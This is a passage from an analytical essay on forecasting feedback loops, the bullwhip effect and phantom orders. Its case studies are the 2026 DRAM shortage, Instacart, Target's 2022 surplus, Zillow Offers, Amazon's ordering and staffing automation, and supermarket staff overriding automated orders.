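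An earlier study by Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007) had found even less amplification. Bray and Mendelson report that only 39 of the 75 American industries it covered amplified variability, and that "retail industries generally do not exhibit the effect". When Cachon, Randall and Schmidt removed seasonal patterns, the number rose to 61. A toy maker can produce steadily all year and sell mostly in December, so its production varies much less than its sales. This smoothing can outweigh a strong overreaction to unexpected changes. In industry totals, one company's surge can also cancel another's slump, so Bray and Mendelson looked at individual companies.

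But their figures were quarterly, which also hides some of the effect. In the table above, the shop's order of 114 and its order of 96 five weeks later could easily fall in the same quarter. The quarter's total would then be 10 above normal, the same as customers' purchases, and the shop would not appear to amplify anything. Fransoo and Udenio cite a mathematical proof that such aggregated data understate the bullwhip effect.

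The second difficulty they raise, which matters more for rationing, is that studies like these generally have no record of orders. Researchers instead work out what a company bought from its sales and the change in its inventory. If a shop orders 300 units and the factory sends 75, the data will show 75. The data leave out unfilled orders, the ones that could mislead a factory most.

Both sets of results can therefore be right. Most companies don't greatly amplify demand from one quarter to the next, partly because seasonal changes are predictable and partly because many firms work to smooth their orders. But we can't infer much from this about how far a supplier can trust its order book in a shortage.

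### The memory-chip shortage of 2026

Lee and colleagues mentioned DRAM, the working memory in computers, as a market said to be much more volatile than the computer market. In 2026 DRAM is in severe shortage because AI data centers need so much of it. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide third-quarter DRAM revenue rose 369% from a year earlier to nearly $200 billion, although the amount of memory shipped rose only about 4%. The contract price of one common chip went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

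With supply nearly fixed, anyone estimating demand has to look at orders, which customers can inflate to secure a larger share. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DRAM prices surged 90-95%, memory suppliers booked two years out* (2026) reported an analyst's claim that the American memory maker Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of the demand of several key customers. That demand is presumably what the customers asked for, and a customer that expects to receive half of what it orders has an obvious reason to order twice as much.

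There is some evidence that buyers do this. Jones (2025), in *Guys, can we please stop inflating orders?*, complained that companies were panicking and placing inflated orders with several suppliers at once. The shortage was of DDR4, an older kind of DRAM that Samsung had said it would stop making. As head of sales at a memory company, Jones was well placed to see this but also had an interest in steadier orders. *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (TrendForce, January 2026) relayed a Nikkei Asia report that the three big makers had begun asking customers to name their own customers and disclose order volumes, to check that the demand was genuine.

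Stockpiling had hurt the memory makers before. According to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding*, buyers overbooked and stockpiled memory during the pandemic, then stopped replacing it, and by the end of 2022 memory sales had dropped by almost a third. The new checks show that the makers take the risk of phantom orders seriously, but not how many such orders there are, and TrendForce gives no count.

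Some customers can't get an order accepted. *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double* (Wang, 2026) describes an electronics distributor that couldn't fully supply its existing customers. The rejected buyers' demand may never appear in a memory maker's order book, or it may appear several times if they try other distributors.

Makers have also turned to a much stricter version of the contracts from the 1990s. In June, Micron announced 16 customer agreements, most covering the five years from 2026 to 2030. Lichtenberg (2026), in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*, describes them as "take-or-pay" contracts, which require customers to pay for the agreed volume whether or not they take it, at prices between a fixed floor and ceiling. Customers backed the agreements with $22 billion in deposits and letters of credit. Lichtenberg writes that Micron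 has already collected the deposits, while Tom's Hardware, in *Micron inks long-term supply agreements worth $100 billion*, reports that Micron expects up-front payments or equivalent commitments.

The share of the market that such contracts cover is less clear. Micron's 16 contracts cover roughly 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its NAND (flash storage) volume, according to its *MU 3Q26 transcript*. Han (2026) puts the industry figure much higher, at up to 70% of capacity, in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*. South Korea's SK hynix has committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to 권 (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*.

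A buyer who must pay for every chip has little reason to order the same chips from three makers, so the contracts are good evidence against duplicate orders, at least for the volume they cover. Klein argues in *Straight Answers* that double ordering explained the 2021–22 shortage but not the current one, because today's largest orders are for data centers already under construction. Klein's company sells electronic components and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is plausible for the biggest buyers.

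Even a buyer with a binding contract may not need the memory. A cloud company that commits to volumes through 2030 is relying on its own forecast of how much AI its customers will use, which may be wrong. Take-or-pay terms could make the error harder to notice. If the cloud company's needs fell in 2028, it would keep paying, Micron's sales would match its plan, and the surplus would build up outside Micron's own inventory. Lichtenberg similarly warns that complacency from long-term contracts can mask a buildup of inventory.

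Meanwhile, memory makers are adding capacity. Micron plans to raise its capital spending from $27 billion in fiscal 2026 to $45 billion in 2027, and one of its new factories in Idaho won't begin operating until late 2028. In the formula for amplification, longer lead times mean larger swings, and a factory takes years to build. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) lists future overcapacity among the risks.

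The first large cuts in orders came in the autumn. 권 reports that Chinese cloud companies had cut their 2027 orders for solid-state drives, which use NAND, by more than North American customers had added. Their reasons included high inventories, which could mean they had ordered too much earlier, as in the beer game. But they also cited trouble getting GPUs and slow progress in making money from AI. A company that can't get GPUs has no use for the drives that go with them, so its stock may have piled up even if it had ordered only what it expected to need.

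Some of the same companies cut orders for server DRAM that their long-term contracts didn't cover, and North American buyers took the freed supply. This is probably the best sign that the DRAM shortage is real, since buyers would have cancelled phantom orders once chips became available. It doesn't show whether the new buyers are installing the chips or storing them in case prices rise further. Storing them is expensive at $48 a chip, but prices had risen more than fivefold in a year, and a buyer who stockpiled early would have saved a lot of money.

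By late November, buyers were rechecking their plans for 2027 and 2028 and DRAM purchasing had slowed slightly, according to TrendForce research reported in Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). TrendForce thought it too early to tell how far demand itself would change. The clearest test will come after makers have already paid for new factories, when those factories open and customers can get everything they order. Duplicate orders should then disappear within months, while data centers that need the memory will keep buying it.

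## What failed in the pandemic, and how the errors came to light

Many retailers have already come through a shortage like the one in memory chips. They ran short of stock in 2020 and 2021, and some had far too much in 2022.

Forecasts failed in two ways during the pandemic, and people often confuse them. First, customers changed what they bought, so forecasts based on their old habits were wrong. A company that only forecast demand and never ordered anything would have made the same errors. Second, companies then had to forecast from sales that empty shelves had reduced and orders that worried buyers had inflated. This was feedback if a company's own forecasts and orders had caused the distortion. Newer data help a company adjust to changes in what customers buy, but can mislead it if its own shortages distorted the data.

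### Telling a changed world from a distorted record

Suppose a shop usually sells 100 packs of toilet paper a week, and forecasts 100 for each of three weeks in March 2020. In each of the first two weeks, customers want 300. The shop has 150 packs in week 1, and its supplier can send only 60 for week 2. By week 3 the supplier has caught up, but most households already have plenty, so customers want only 50 packs.

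| Week | Demand | Stock | Sales | Forecast compared with demand | Forecast compared with sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 200 too low | 50 too low |
| 2 | 300 | 60 | 60 | 200 too low | 40 too high |
| 3 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 50 too high | 50 too high |

In week 2 the forecast was 200 packs too low, but in the shop's records it looks 40 too high. An analyst who averaged the three weeks of sales would cut the forecast from 100 to 87, although customers had wanted an average of 217 a week.

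The jump in demand was a change in the world. The limit of 150 packs in week 1 was feedback, because the shop had used its own forecast to decide how much to stock. The limit in week 2 also hid demand, but it came from the supplier's shortage, not the shop's forecast.

To tell feedback from ordinary change, a company can ask whether a different forecast would have changed the recorded outcome. In week 3 it would not have, since customers wanted 50 packs and the shelf was full. That week's recorded error is real, and retraining on such weeks will help. In week 1 a different forecast would have changed the outcome. With a forecast of 200, the shop might have stocked 250 packs, and it would have sold them all.

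For March 2020, a chain with many stores can roughly compare those that had stock all week with those that ran out. If sales in the well-stocked stores are also far from the forecast, demand has probably changed. If sales are low only in the stores that ran out, the shortage is the more likely cause. A store may have kept its stock because fewer people nearby were panicking, so the comparison is only rough.

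Recorded errors also help distinguish a change in the world from feedback. A change in the world usually increases them suddenly, while feedback often reduces them by pulling sales toward the forecast. A sudden collapse in measured accuracy is a serious problem, but the company can still see it in its records.

### Instacart's availability model

Few companies seem to have published how much accuracy their models lost in 2020. Instacart, an American company whose shoppers collect groceries from other companies' stores, is an exception. It says its availability model estimates the probability that a shopper will find a particular item in a particular store.

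The metric Instacart used to evaluate this model fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March 2020, according to *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020). The figures are the company's own, and the article doesn't make clear what they measure. It links the metric to how many items shoppers find, but also describes it as how often the model is correct. These aren't the same, because a model that correctly predicts an empty shelf is accurate even though the shopper finds nothing.

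The model failed mainly because customers changed their behavior. People who used to buy toilet paper occasionally were clearing the shelves, and Instacart's order volume was up 500% on the year before, according to the company's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*. Instacart's customers helped empty the stores, but they would have wanted toilet paper whatever the model predicted.

Instacart could see the problem quickly because its shoppers mark each item as found or not found. A shopper standing in front of the shelf checks the prediction soon after the customer orders. The company's engineers then made several repairs:

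- They trained the model on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks.
- They recalculated the predictions, which covered hundreds of millions of items, every hour instead of every three.
- They retuned the settings that engineers choose before training a model.

By June 9 the metric had recovered to about 85%, three-quarters of the way from 61% back to 93%. Some of the recovery may have come from stores restocking, which would make items easier to find and to predict.

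Using only recent data suited Instacart because it wanted to predict what was on the shelf, and those data showed that. The same fix could have hurt a grocer trying to forecast demand. In the toilet paper example, a forecast based only on week 2 would be 60 packs, when customers had wanted 300.

Instacart says its models respond slowly to abrupt changes because they need many new observations. As a quicker remedy, its engineers later added adjustable thresholds that determine which items customers can buy. The engineers can set these separately for each retailer, location or category without retraining the models.

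But this remedy can create a feedback loop. Suppose customers order 100 items equally often. Eighty of them each have a 95% chance of being on the shelf, and the other 20 each have a 30% chance. Shoppers will find 82% of what customers order. If Instacart hides the doubtful 20, the share rises to 95%, even though the model hasn't improved. Nobody orders the hidden items, so no shopper looks for them, and Instacart may not notice when the store restocks them.

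The company kept one source of evidence on scarce goods by adding a "Request" button, which lets customers ask for an item even after they are warned that it is running low. The button was meant to manage customers' expectations, but each request also sends a shopper to check a shelf that the app might otherwise have treated as empty.

### Amplified orders during the pandemic

Manufacturers were further from the shelf than Instacart's shoppers, and many had to judge demand from orders. There is some evidence that the bullwhip effect grew during the pandemic.

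Saricioglu, Erol Genevois and Cedolin (2025), in *Impact of COVID-19 on The Bullwhip Effect Across U.S. Industries*, used panel data that follow the same manufacturing, wholesale and retail industries over time. They found that the pandemic significantly amplified the bullwhip effect, but that industries responded differently. They think the structure of each industry's supply chain helps to explain the differences. Sarıcıoğlu (2024) emphasizes forecasting techniques that can capture nonlinear changes.

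This is useful evidence that amplification grew, but "significantly" doesn't necessarily mean the increase was large. The cause is also hard to identify because the pandemic hit every American industry at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Closed factories and delayed ships could make a company's purchases uneven even if its planners placed steady orders. As in the earlier studies, industry totals can also hide what individual companies did.

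For *Managing the great bullwhip effects caused by COVID-19*, Zighan (2021) interviewed 41 people online. The study attributes the bullwhip effect both to sudden changes in customers' buying and to businesses' inaccurate anticipation of what would happen. This matches the distinction between a changed world and a company's response to it. But interviews can't measure how much each cause contributed, and people may remember a customer's surprising behavior more easily than a bad order of their own.

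Neither study shows that forecasting software caused the amplification.

### Target's surplus of 2022

Target, an American chain with nearly 2,000 stores, had too much stock after two years of having too little. When its sales accelerated in early 2020, inventory didn't keep up, chief operating officer John Mulligan said on the *TGT Q1 2022 Earnings Call* (2022). Customers were buying televisions, kitchen appliances and outdoor furniture, and government stimulus payments increased demand further. Home-goods sales in the first quarter of 2022 were still more than 40% higher than in the same quarter of 2019.

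In the second half of 2021, freight became slower and more expensive. Target brought some products in early to protect itself against delays. Longer delivery times also increased the stock it carried.

Companies had to make these decisions well before the sales. Target's chief financial officer, Michael Fiddelke, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facing huge inventory, Target cuts vendor orders, prices* that many of the products Target later cancelled took nine months to produce. At that pace, a chain that wanted garden chairs in March 2022 had to order them around June 2021, only a few months after that spring's stimulus payments.

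In March 2022, sales growth in clothing, home goods and electronics slowed sharply. Customers were traveling again, and Target's luggage sales grew by more than 50% in the quarter. Managers had expected growth to slow a year after the stimulus payments, but not by so much.

On May 18, 2022, Target reported first-quarter inventory of $15.1 billion, 43% more than a year earlier, although sales had grown by only 4%. Operating margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, had fallen from 9.8% to 5.3%. Target expected a similar margin in the second quarter.

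Less than three weeks later, on June 7, 2022, Target announced that it had cut its expected margin to about 2%. It said it would mark down more goods, cancel orders and revise its sales forecasts. Target's second-quarter results (2022) showed an even lower margin of 1.2%, with operating income down 87%, from $2.5 billion to $321 million. The company had also cut its planned autumn deliveries of non-essential goods by more than $1.5 billion. Target reported that operating income for the full year fell 57% to $3.8 billion.

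### How large the surplus was

The 43% rise in inventory overstates Target's mistake, because part of it reflected higher product costs, early deliveries and longer lead times, and the company had been short of stock in earlier periods. A fairer measure is how long the stock would last, which rose from about 8.2 weeks of cost of sales in the first quarter of 2021 to about 10.6 weeks a year later. At the earlier ratio, Target would have held about $3.4 billion less inventory. Target held some of that extra stock deliberately to protect against delays, so the unwanted amount may have been smaller.

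Anyone who checked only Target's company-wide sales forecast would have found it accurate. Chief growth officer Christina Hennington said first-quarter comparable sales growth of just over 3% was in line with expectations. Within that total, food and beauty products had sold well, but televisions had not.

The second quarter resembled the coat chain's winter. Revenue grew by 3.5%, but gross margin fell from 30.4% of sales to 21.5%. On sales of $25.7 billion, that drop amounts to about $2.3 billion, slightly more than the fall in operating income. Markdowns and written-down stock were the main reasons, but freight, theft and the cost of handling the surplus also contributed.

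Customers' buying began to change around March. Target disclosed the problem roughly two and a half months later, and took more than five months to report the full damage for the second quarter. Managers saw the problem before the public did, but apparently not by March 1, when they presented their outlook to investors. Chief executive Brian Cornell said they had not anticipated the rapid shifts that followed.

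### What Target's models and managers each contributed

Most of Target's error came from an ordinary shift in demand, from televisions to suitcases, that its forecasts didn't cause. Macy's, Kohl's and Walmart also cited rising inventories that quarter, and Walmart said it wished it had never had 20% of its elevated inventory. Several large retailers are unlikely to have independently developed the same software fault.

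Feedback may still have made the surplus larger. Empty shelves in 2020 and 2021 would have made Target's sales records understate demand, giving planners a good reason to order more than the records suggested, though they couldn't easily tell how much more. A correction that was right during the boom would have been too large once customers lost interest. This explanation is plausible, but Target's public figures don't show how much of the surplus came from such corrections.

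It is also unclear what Target's software recommended. Hennington said that managers relied on "numerous forecasts" and estimates from inside and outside the company because nobody had experienced such circumstances. That suggests people combined several predictions instead of following one model. People also chose to bring goods in early and to clear the surplus quickly. Cornell defended the quick clearance as cheaper and less disruptive than storing the surplus for months.

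Neil Saunders, an analyst at GlobalData, put more emphasis on Target's judgment, saying in a comment reported by Supply Chain Dive that the company had badly misjudged demand and focused too much on getting products in at any cost. Target's executives largely accepted responsibility. Cornell said "We own that" of the missed changes, and Fiddelke referred to categories "that we misforecast".

These statements don't rule out a poor statistical forecast. But even if a model produced one, managers chose how much to rely on it, knowing that conditions were unusual.

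### Zillow's estimates become offers

Zillow used estimates of home values to make offers on homes, much as Target used forecasts of customer demand to place orders. Zillow runs a property website known for its Zestimate, a computer's estimate of what a home would sell for. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought, renovated and resold homes.

iBuyers, short for instant buyers, are companies that buy homes from owners and resell them, which spares the owners a long sale. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* that iBuyers earned a spread of 5%. They also found that a simple formula based on a home's characteristics explained iBuyers' prices well, which is consistent with iBuyers using algorithms to set prices.

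A company can lose money this way even if its algorithm is right on average. Suppose a group of homes look identical in the data, but half are worth $320,000 and half are worth $280,000 because of problems the data don't show. The algorithm values each home at $300,000, and the company offers that amount. Only the owners of the worse homes accept, so the company overpays by $20,000 for every home it buys. An expected spread of 5%, or $15,000, would not cover that loss.

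Economists call this adverse selection, because the people who accept an offer are the ones the buyer least wants. Amit Seru, one of Buchak's coauthors, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that if a buyer offers an average price for peaches and lemons, the owner of a peach feels insulted and the owner of a lemon is delighted. A discussion broadcast by WCBE gave noisy neighbors and a bad-smelling basement as examples of what an algorithm can miss.

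iBuyers mainly sell speed, and a thorough inspection would slow them down. Zhang, Lu and Gui point out in *iBuyer vs Agent* that iBuyers instead rely on information from the seller, who has an obvious reason to leave out defects. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers chose homes that were easy to value and quick to resell, which can reduce the risk.

The company's offers determine which homes it will later have resale prices for, which is a form of feedback. Its algorithm could be accurate across all home sales in a city and still value the homes the company bought too highly, an error the company would find if it checked only its own purchases.

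### The end of Zillow Offers

Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. In mid-October it paused new purchases for the rest of the year. It blamed limited capacity, according to Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*. At the end of October it was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported.

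On November 2, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers, its home-buying business. It wrote down its inventory by about $304 million because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter.

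Zillow also planned to cut about 25% of its workforce. Michigan Public reported that the company had more than 6,400 employees and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported roughly 8,000, so the cut would be about 1,600 to 2,000 jobs.

### Was the algorithm alone at fault?

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow explained that it had to predict prices three to six months ahead. It wanted its results per home to stay within two percentage points of its goal, and they didn't. In the letter, Zillow cited the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then an unprecedented rise in prices. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing data firm Zonda, told Builder that "COVID broke our models".

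But Zillow reported forecasting errors in both directions. Adverse selection alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because hidden defects make a company pay too much whether the market is rising or falling. So a changing housing market must have caused at least some of the errors.

A rising market can also hide adverse selection. If the company pays $300,000 for a home worth $280,000, and the home's value rises by $30,000 before resale, the home sells for $310,000. The company makes $10,000 before costs, and nobody has an urgent reason to investigate why it didn't make $30,000. The overpayment leads to a loss before costs only if the home's value rises by less than $20,000.

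Managers also made the errors more expensive by expanding quickly. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow Offers bought more than three homes for each one it sold. Its revenue was $1.17 billion, up from $186 million a year earlier, when the pandemic had cut its business. Zillow reported that limited capacity for renovation and resale had delayed some sales into the fourth quarter. A home waiting for renovation is exposed to the housing market for longer than planned, so a shortage of builders can make a reasonable price forecast inaccurate.

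MIT Sloan Management Review's *Predictive Models Can Lose the Plot* uses Zillow as an example of "algorithmic inertia", in which an organization relies on models but fails to keep pace with change. That is partly a criticism of the people using the algorithm, who decided how many offers to make and how much loss the company could bear if the estimates were wrong.

Zillow could separate the effect of the market from the effect of adverse selection by looking at homes whose owners had refused its offers. In the earlier example, suppose Zillow offers $300,000 for each home and all prices then fall by $10,000. The homes it bought now sell for $270,000, and those it didn't buy sell for $310,000. The average across both groups is $290,000, so the market explains $10,000 of the $30,000 loss on each purchase and adverse selection explains the other $20,000.

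This works only if the company made offers on a representative set of homes and most of the owners who refused later sold to someone else. Owners who kept their homes leave no price to compare. Still, it would be much better evidence than the total loss, which almost any mixture of the two causes could have produced. Zillow's announcement didn't divide the $304 million this way, so the claim that the algorithm alone was at fault goes beyond the evidence.

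### Resale prices and cash

Zillow's errors were harder to hide than the coat chain's because Zillow had to resell the houses it bought. A retailer that forecasts unit sales can cut the price until the forecast comes true. Zillow had forecast the resale price, so selling a house for less was a forecast error. The forecast could come true only if someone outside the company paid that price.

Even so, much of the loss that Zillow announced in November was also a forecast. Fortune (2021) reported that the company still had 9,800 homes to sell and contracts to buy 8,200 more, and expected to lose 5% to 7% on them. Zillow calculated the write-down by comparing what it had paid with its latest estimates of future prices. Under accounting rules, companies must recognize such losses before a sale, so the losses are reported earlier but are less certain.

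Zillow reported in its February 2022 shareholder letter that it was selling homes faster than it had anticipated and on better terms than it had projected. It still lost an average of $25,000 on each home it sold in the fourth quarter, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. The same article describes $881 million as a write-down, but the *Wall Street Journal* headline it cites gives that figure as the home-flipping business's loss for all of 2021.

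Zillow can influence home prices because buyers and sellers can look up its estimates, called Zestimates. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) models what happens when published estimates influence sale prices and an algorithm then learns from those sales. It measures how much people rely on Zestimates by using Zillow's updates to its algorithm, which can change an estimate when nothing about the home has changed.

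Suppose a home is worth $300,000 but the website values it at $320,000. If buyers weight the estimate at 40% and their own judgment at 60%, they will pay $308,000. The algorithm's recorded error is then $12,000 instead of $20,000, and the inflated sale goes into the data for valuing similar homes. The paper finds that such an algorithm becomes overconfident, because platforms calculate confidence from errors like these. The loop would disappear if experts wrote fixed pricing rules, because the algorithm would no longer learn from sales it had influenced.

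This result is mainly theoretical, and it can't explain why Zillow Offers lost money. If anything, buyers who trusted a high Zestimate would have paid more for Zillow's homes and reduced its losses. But resale prices may therefore understate how wrong the estimates were. The company's cash is a better check on whether the business worked, although a rising market can also produce a profit.

This outside evidence was less useful the later it arrived. An Instacart shopper could report an empty shelf soon after a customer placed an order, and the company could change its next prediction within hours. Zillow could see an error only after it had renovated a home and found a buyer, and Target only after shoppers ignored goods it had ordered months before. By the time their losses were clear, Zillow had agreed to buy thousands more homes, and factories were making more of the products Target's customers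 no longer wanted.

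## How planners lose the means to correct the model

A planner can sometimes correct a forecast long before a loss appears in the accounts. For example, a buyer who hears that a brand is about to advertise heavily can raise the order the same day. The buyer needs authority to change the order, information the model doesn't have, and enough forecasting practice to judge how big the change should be. Companies that automate their ordering can weaken all three, often for good reasons.

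### Amazon's "Hands off the Wheel"

Amazon's vendor managers used to decide how much of a product to buy, when it should arrive and which warehouses should hold it, then negotiate a price with the brand. In 2012, senior leaders began to ask whether people needed to do this work. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by Alex Kantrowitz, describes how a team led by Ralf Herbrich, who became director of machine learning that November, began with textbook forecasting methods. These worked for at most 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, and they failed for products that sold only occasionally. The team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what Amazon's staff had done.

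People had placed most of those earlier orders, so the team could compare its software with human buyers. As the software took over the buying, the team lost that comparison. Engineers reviewing a year of automated orders can compare a new formula only with an older one.

Amazon first showed the forecasts to vendor managers as advice. In 2015 the program became Hands off the Wheel, and senior leaders soon set high goals for the share of retail employees' actions to be automated. The program grew to cover forecasting, pricing, purchasing and inventory planning, and parts of marketing and negotiation.

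Overriding Amazon's software became harder in stages. At first, managers could easily raise an order after hearing about a brand's marketing campaign, according to *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a 2018 Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times based on interviews with current and former employees. Later, managers had to justify each override, and the pressure to automate made them reluctant to try. TheWrap adds that some changes needed approval from a category manager, a senior executive in charge of a group of products.

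Requiring buyers to give a reason for changing a forecast discourages careless changes, but it also discourages useful ones. A buyer who wrongly overrides the software leaves a written record of the mistake, which they can avoid by accepting a poor forecast. Buyers stop making small corrections first, because nobody will ask a senior executive to approve five extra units of one product, even if the same error affects 10,000 products and loses the company 50,000 sales.

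Former employees praised the results. "It's a better model," said Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, in the Los Angeles Times, which also reported that software had taken over thousands of hours of forecasting, planning and negotiation. According to a short article on Amazon's website, the aim was to move staff to new projects, not to eliminate jobs, and the strategy appears to have worked. None of these accounts gives a figure for forecast accuracy, stockouts or profit. The gains are still plausible, because no team of buyers could think carefully about 20 million products.

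The scale also limits how much people can check. In a 2022 talk, *Anomaly Detection in Automated Buying Systems*, Amazon scientists Bishop and Mital say that the company's buying systems produce hundreds of billions of recommendations a year. Even 200 billion would be more than 6,000 a second. Amazon therefore uses other software to look for faulty inputs and "stop egregious automated buys". Software that compares today's inputs with past ones should catch a price with a misplaced decimal point. It is less likely to catch a forecast that stockouts have lowered a little every month, because each forecast will look much like the recent ones.

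### Enforcing decisions in order to measure them

In July 2026, Business Insider reported on Amazon documents about warehouse staffing that made a case for restricting overrides further. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed account of the report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes software that calculates how many workers each area of a warehouse needs and recommends moving them. One of the tools rechecks staffing every few minutes. The documents projected that this tool could save nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year, according to *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks.

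Some managers kept more people than the software recommended, or edited time records to hide the extra hours. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager asked engineers to turn it off at once and promised to explain later, and a product manager agreed within minutes. Other managers complained that the software overreacted to short dips in the number of packages, or took people away from urgent work. One asked whether the software accounted for the fact that a large, strong employee could catch up on work faster than a small 67-year-old.

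The documents cited this resistance as a reason for more control. They argued that managers' changes and old habits would undermine even the best model, and that Amazon couldn't truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. According to Shopifreaks, one document stated, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." Amazon disputed the report's premise. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of American sites, where managers still made the final decisions. It also said some of the quoted views came from an early planning document and didn't describe the current system. The documents are therefore better evidence of what some people at Amazon wanted than of what the company now does.

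An example with invented figures shows why their argument about measurement is a good one. Suppose the software recommends a staffing level for each of 100 shifts. Managers follow it on 70 shifts, and it is right on 63 of them. On the other 30 shifts managers use their own numbers, so nobody finds out whether the recommended number would have worked. The software's true accuracy could be anywhere from 63%, if the managers stepped in only when it was wrong, to 93%, if they stepped in only when it was right. A company that scored only the 70 shifts would report 90%. If it enforced all 100 recommendations, it would get one accuracy figure instead of a range.

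But that figure wouldn't show whether the software was better than the managers. If the software was right on 80 of the 100 shifts, the managers might have been right on 70 or on 95, and the company couldn't tell which because their decisions were never tried. The company would also have to accept late packages on shifts when a manager could see that the recommendation was wrong. It could learn both how often the software is right and whether it does better than the managers, with fewer late packages, by enforcing the software's decisions on randomly chosen shifts and leaving the rest to managers.

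Enforcing a plan also reveals less about buying than about staffing. Unsorted packages visibly pile up in a warehouse with too few people, but a shop that sticks to an order for too few sandwiches won't learn how many more it could have sold.

IT之家 reports that Amazon's targets for 2026 included fewer manual changes to staffing. Amazon could meet that target by improving the software until managers agreed with it, or by preventing managers from overriding it.

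### Planners who cut orders after a stockout

Companies have good reason to worry about overrides. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* studied an upmarket European supermarket chain where software proposes orders and store staff can change them. The researchers collected 20,787 ordering decisions over 12 weeks, covering 472 packaged meats and ready-made meals in three stores. In each store, one person was responsible for each product group.

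Staff were more likely to order less than the software proposed if the product had run out in the previous week, which seems an odd response to a stockout. They did so in 20.7% of cases after a recent stockout (410 of 1,982) and 14.6% of cases without one (1,370 of 9,361). They were also less likely to order more than proposed, doing so in 3.5% of cases after a recent stockout and 6.1% without one.

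The researchers attribute this to censorship bias, the tendency to treat sales during a stockout as total demand. Suppose 20 people want a ready-made curry, but the shop has 12 and sells out at noon. Software that corrects for stockouts estimates the missing demand and proposes 20 for the next day. A planner who sees sales of 12 thinks 20 is too many and orders 12. The shop sells out again and throws nothing away, so the order looks right even though it undid the software's correction.

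The raw gap of six percentage points exaggerates the effect, because products that run out may differ from others. After adjusting for product, store, weekday, weather and other factors, the researchers estimated that a recent stockout made staff 1.9 percentage points more likely to cut an order. That is still a noticeable increase, since staff cut only 8.6% of all orders, including those the software had set at zero. Anchoring, in which people judge a proposal by comparing it with their usual order, was a stronger predictor.

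Cuts made after a stockout were riskier. The researchers' statistical model gave a 37% chance of a stockout after such a cut, compared with 15% after a cut with no recent stockout. Judging by the model's coefficients, about 70% of that gap arises because a product that has just run out is more likely to run out again whatever the planner does. The rest suggests censorship bias, meaning that planners' cuts were particularly ill-judged when a stockout had hidden some of the demand.

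A year later the researchers collected data from two more stores, where staff had made 842 cuts. Only 154 were followed by a stockout, so most did no visible harm. The researchers then simulated three rules for blocking cuts:

| Cuts that the rule blocks | Number blocked | Followed by a stockout | Change in profit | Change in cost of holding stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than 8 units | 549 | 111 (20%) | +0.60% | +4.10% |
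| Larger than 8 units | 293 | 43 (15%) | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Made within a week of a stockout | 128 | 51 (40%) | +1.05% | +1.02% |

Profit on these products averaged 4.14 times the cost of holding them, so the third rule would have earned slightly more than four times what it cost. Staff could still have made 85% of the cuts they wanted, and would have lost authority only where they are known to lack an important fact. But 77 of the 128 cuts the rule would have blocked had not led to a stockout, and some of those probably reflected knowledge about customers.

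The simulation counted every stockout that followed a cut as one the rule would have prevented, although some of those products would have run out later that day anyway. The researchers also had to use their own sales forecasts to estimate how much more the stores would have sold. And the rule makes sense only if the software corrects properly for stockouts. If stockouts had already lowered the software's proposal, blocking a further cut would leave that error in place.

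### When overrides help

Other studies of overrides reached different conclusions. According to *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) found that store managers' changes could improve automated orders for goods that don't spoil. The managers expected unusual peaks in demand or wanted earlier deliveries for practical reasons. The same review reports that Fildes and colleagues (2009) found that planners who lowered a computer's forecast tended to make it more accurate. This is probably because people are usually optimistic about sales and afraid of running out, so they lower a forecast only when they have good evidence.

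That finding does not necessarily contradict the supermarket study, because a more accurate forecast can still leave a shelf poorly stocked. If a company scores forecasts against sales, a planner who lowers both the forecast and the order may improve the score by causing a stockout. Studies that measure profit are therefore more useful for judging overrides than studies that measure accuracy.

Two experiments on letting staff intervene in automated decisions found opposite effects on profit. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment in the car industry and found that profit fell when merchants, the staff who manage a retailer's products, could override a decision tool. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes a later experiment at a chain selling spare parts, where letting merchants change the forecast that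 went into the inventory software raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation.

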